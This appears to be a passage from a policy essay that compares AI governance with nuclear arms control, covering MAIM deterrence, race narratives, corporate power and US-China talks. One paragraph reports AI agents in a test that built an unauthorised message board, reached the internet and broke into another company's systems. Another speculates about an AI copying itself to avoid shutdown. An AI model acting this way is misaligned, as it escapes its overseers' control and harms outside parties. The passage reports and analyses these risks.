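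McNamara's analysts could estimate deaths for a given number of warheads, but nobody can say in advance whether a cyberattack would delay an AI project by a week or a year. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often go wrong without sabotage, and count this as an advantage because it gives saboteurs cover. But that cover weakens deterrence. A government that blames bad luck for a sabotaged run learns nothing about its rival's resolve, so secret sabotage may slow one project without deterring the next. A government may also blame its rival for an accidental failure. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge, and the attacks that are hardest to detect do the least to make it so.

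Leaders may not be deterrable in the way MAIM requires either. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) object that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to get the message. In their later triple-risk paper with Rendall, they argue that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they would neither fear sabotage nor think of committing it. They find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they allow that this could change if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

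The nuclear record gives their doubts some support. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered crippling the Chinese nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not, and it had not attacked the Soviet programme either. They offer the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant with the Stuxnet computer worm as a model, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and neither did Iraq or Syria when Israel carried out air strikes on them.

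Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that MAIM could make AI itself less safe. Governments in such a stand-off would want systems that strongly favoured their own side and policed the other, and training for those traits might produce systems that seek power. They expect the arrangement to be temporary because better chips and methods would make dangerous projects smaller and easier to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this. They do not intend the stand-off to last for decades, and they hope governments will use it to agree on inspections and shared off-switches. They can also partly answer the objection about escalation, since their critics concede that an unrestrained race would raise that risk too.

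MAIM may therefore be a better description of what frightened governments would be tempted to do than of a balance they could rely on. In 1950s terms, it resembles the period before either side had protected its bombers, when both had reason to act early.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby suggested that somewhat more powerful Chinese AI might even be stabilising, noting that the only country to drop atomic bombs in war did so when no other country had any. But two countries with equally advanced AI are in the same position as two countries with protected missiles only if each could do the other unacceptable harm after being attacked. Equality would also do nothing to prevent an accident in either country's laboratories.

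### Three risks at once

Rendall and colleagues think that earlier arms races exposed countries to two dangers, being overtaken and stumbling into war, and that AI adds a third, losing control of the technology. Measures against one danger can make another worse. A government that fears being overtaken will spend less time on safety, and secrecy will make it harder for scientists in different countries to compare warnings. Oppenheimer compared the two nuclear powers to scorpions in a bottle, each with only the other to fear, but the winner of an AI race could be harmed by its own invention.

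Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence at all. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's finding that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of them in the technology industry. This recalls the alarm over the missile gap. The comparison is a reason to guard against exaggeration, but it does not settle whether China is racing, because a government could pursue superintelligence without saying so. Rendall and colleagues worry that China may start to race if Americans keep telling it that a race is under way.

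Talk of a new Manhattan Project encourages the same belief. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme to acquire advanced AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, lists this framing among the under-examined parts of the nuclear comparison. The original project began partly out of fear of a German bomb, but by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near having one.

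### Companies, copies and agents

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control ever since. Private companies are building the most advanced AI, partly to make money. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, argue that the leading laboratories can now change global security faster than states can write rules for them.

Rebecca Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A company head who releases a powerful model also makes a decision that could harm millions, though the harm would come later and through people who misuse the model. She thinks the president is more restrained, because voters choose him, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an unlawful order, while executives answer to investors. The president's restraints are weaker than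 they sound, since impeachment would not help in the half hour a missile takes to arrive. But her point about consent still holds, because the public elects the president and does not elect executives.

In her War on the Rocks essay, Gibbons also contrasts the two technologies on what the Pentagon calls "surety", meaning that weapons stay safe, secure and under positive control. Armed guards protect nuclear weapons in a few places, while AI companies make money by selling their products as widely as possible. Limiting the hydrogen bomb did not require millions of customers to give up a product, whereas any limit on AI means forgoing medicines, software and profits that people can already see. The planners of 1946 faced a mild version of this trade-off, and promised that their international authority would supply energy as well as safety.

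Software also spreads more easily than bombs. Anyone who obtains a trained model can copy, move and adapt it, as Digi24 notes in its account of the Foreign Affairs essay. Unlike someone who stole a warhead in 1960, someone who steals a model can run as many copies as his computers allow, and if he publishes it, no government can recall it. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argued that policymakers should therefore worry less about locking AI down and more about agreeing on responsible behaviour. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* likewise predicts that AI will follow the path of other information technologies. These arguments are stronger for systems that are already widespread than for the few frontier models, which still need data centres that are hard to hide.

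The deepest difference is that an AI system, unlike a missile, may do things nobody ordered. Gibbons describes an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents in a closed environment. Its staff believed the task they had set was impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided themselves into teams. They then found a way onto the internet and broke into another company's systems, those of Hugging Face, to get the information they needed.

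Fear of retaliation restrained Khrushchev because he had cities, a party and a family to lose, but an AI system has none of these. A threat to switch it off might deter it, but only if its goals gave it a reason to keep running and it could not first copy itself elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues think that in a conflict between people and such a system, both might have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate. This is the same as Schelling's burglar problem, except that nobody knows the AI system's goals.

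The Foreign Affairs essay adds that AI differs politically from the bomb because no event like Hiroshima has turned abstract fear of it into action. Incidents like the one at Hugging Face worried officials, but they did no large-scale damage and most people never noticed them. The essay argues that waiting for something worse is too dangerous. But Hiroshima did not lead to international control of the bomb, so an AI disaster might make governments feel more urgency without bringing them to an agreement.

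### Who decides

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

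The companies need a measure, as McNamara did. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, published its own figures and offered to collaborate. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The launcher freeze of 1972 had a similar flaw, because it did not limit warheads. A poor measure can still be useful if the parties revise it quickly. But a limit that companies set for themselves also leaves open who would judge the safeguards and what would happen to a company that ignored the verdict.

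People at the same companies disagree about how much authority humans should keep. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026), that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decisions to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Alexandr Wang, by then Meta's head of AI, argued for keeping people in charge. Anthropic said it trains its models not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car.

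The distinction is clear at the extremes. It is harder to apply to a system that drafts every option a minister sees, or one that must respond to an attack faster than any officer could. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to lose control through a series of sensible steps like these, each of which saves time or money. Brodie wanted a similar step in 1946, when he argued that a commander should be able to retaliate without waiting for Washington. Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine went further and would retaliate without any human decision.

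In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said the two countries needed some joint guardrails but did not describe them (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements.

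Like the emergency line of 1963, an incident channel could help by giving a frightened government someone to ask. The promise about military decisions is harder to check, because an inspector cannot see from outside whether an officer weighs a machine's advice or merely approves it. Neither measure limits what companies may build. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. A government that has no power to stop its own companies can hardly promise a rival that they will stay within a limit.
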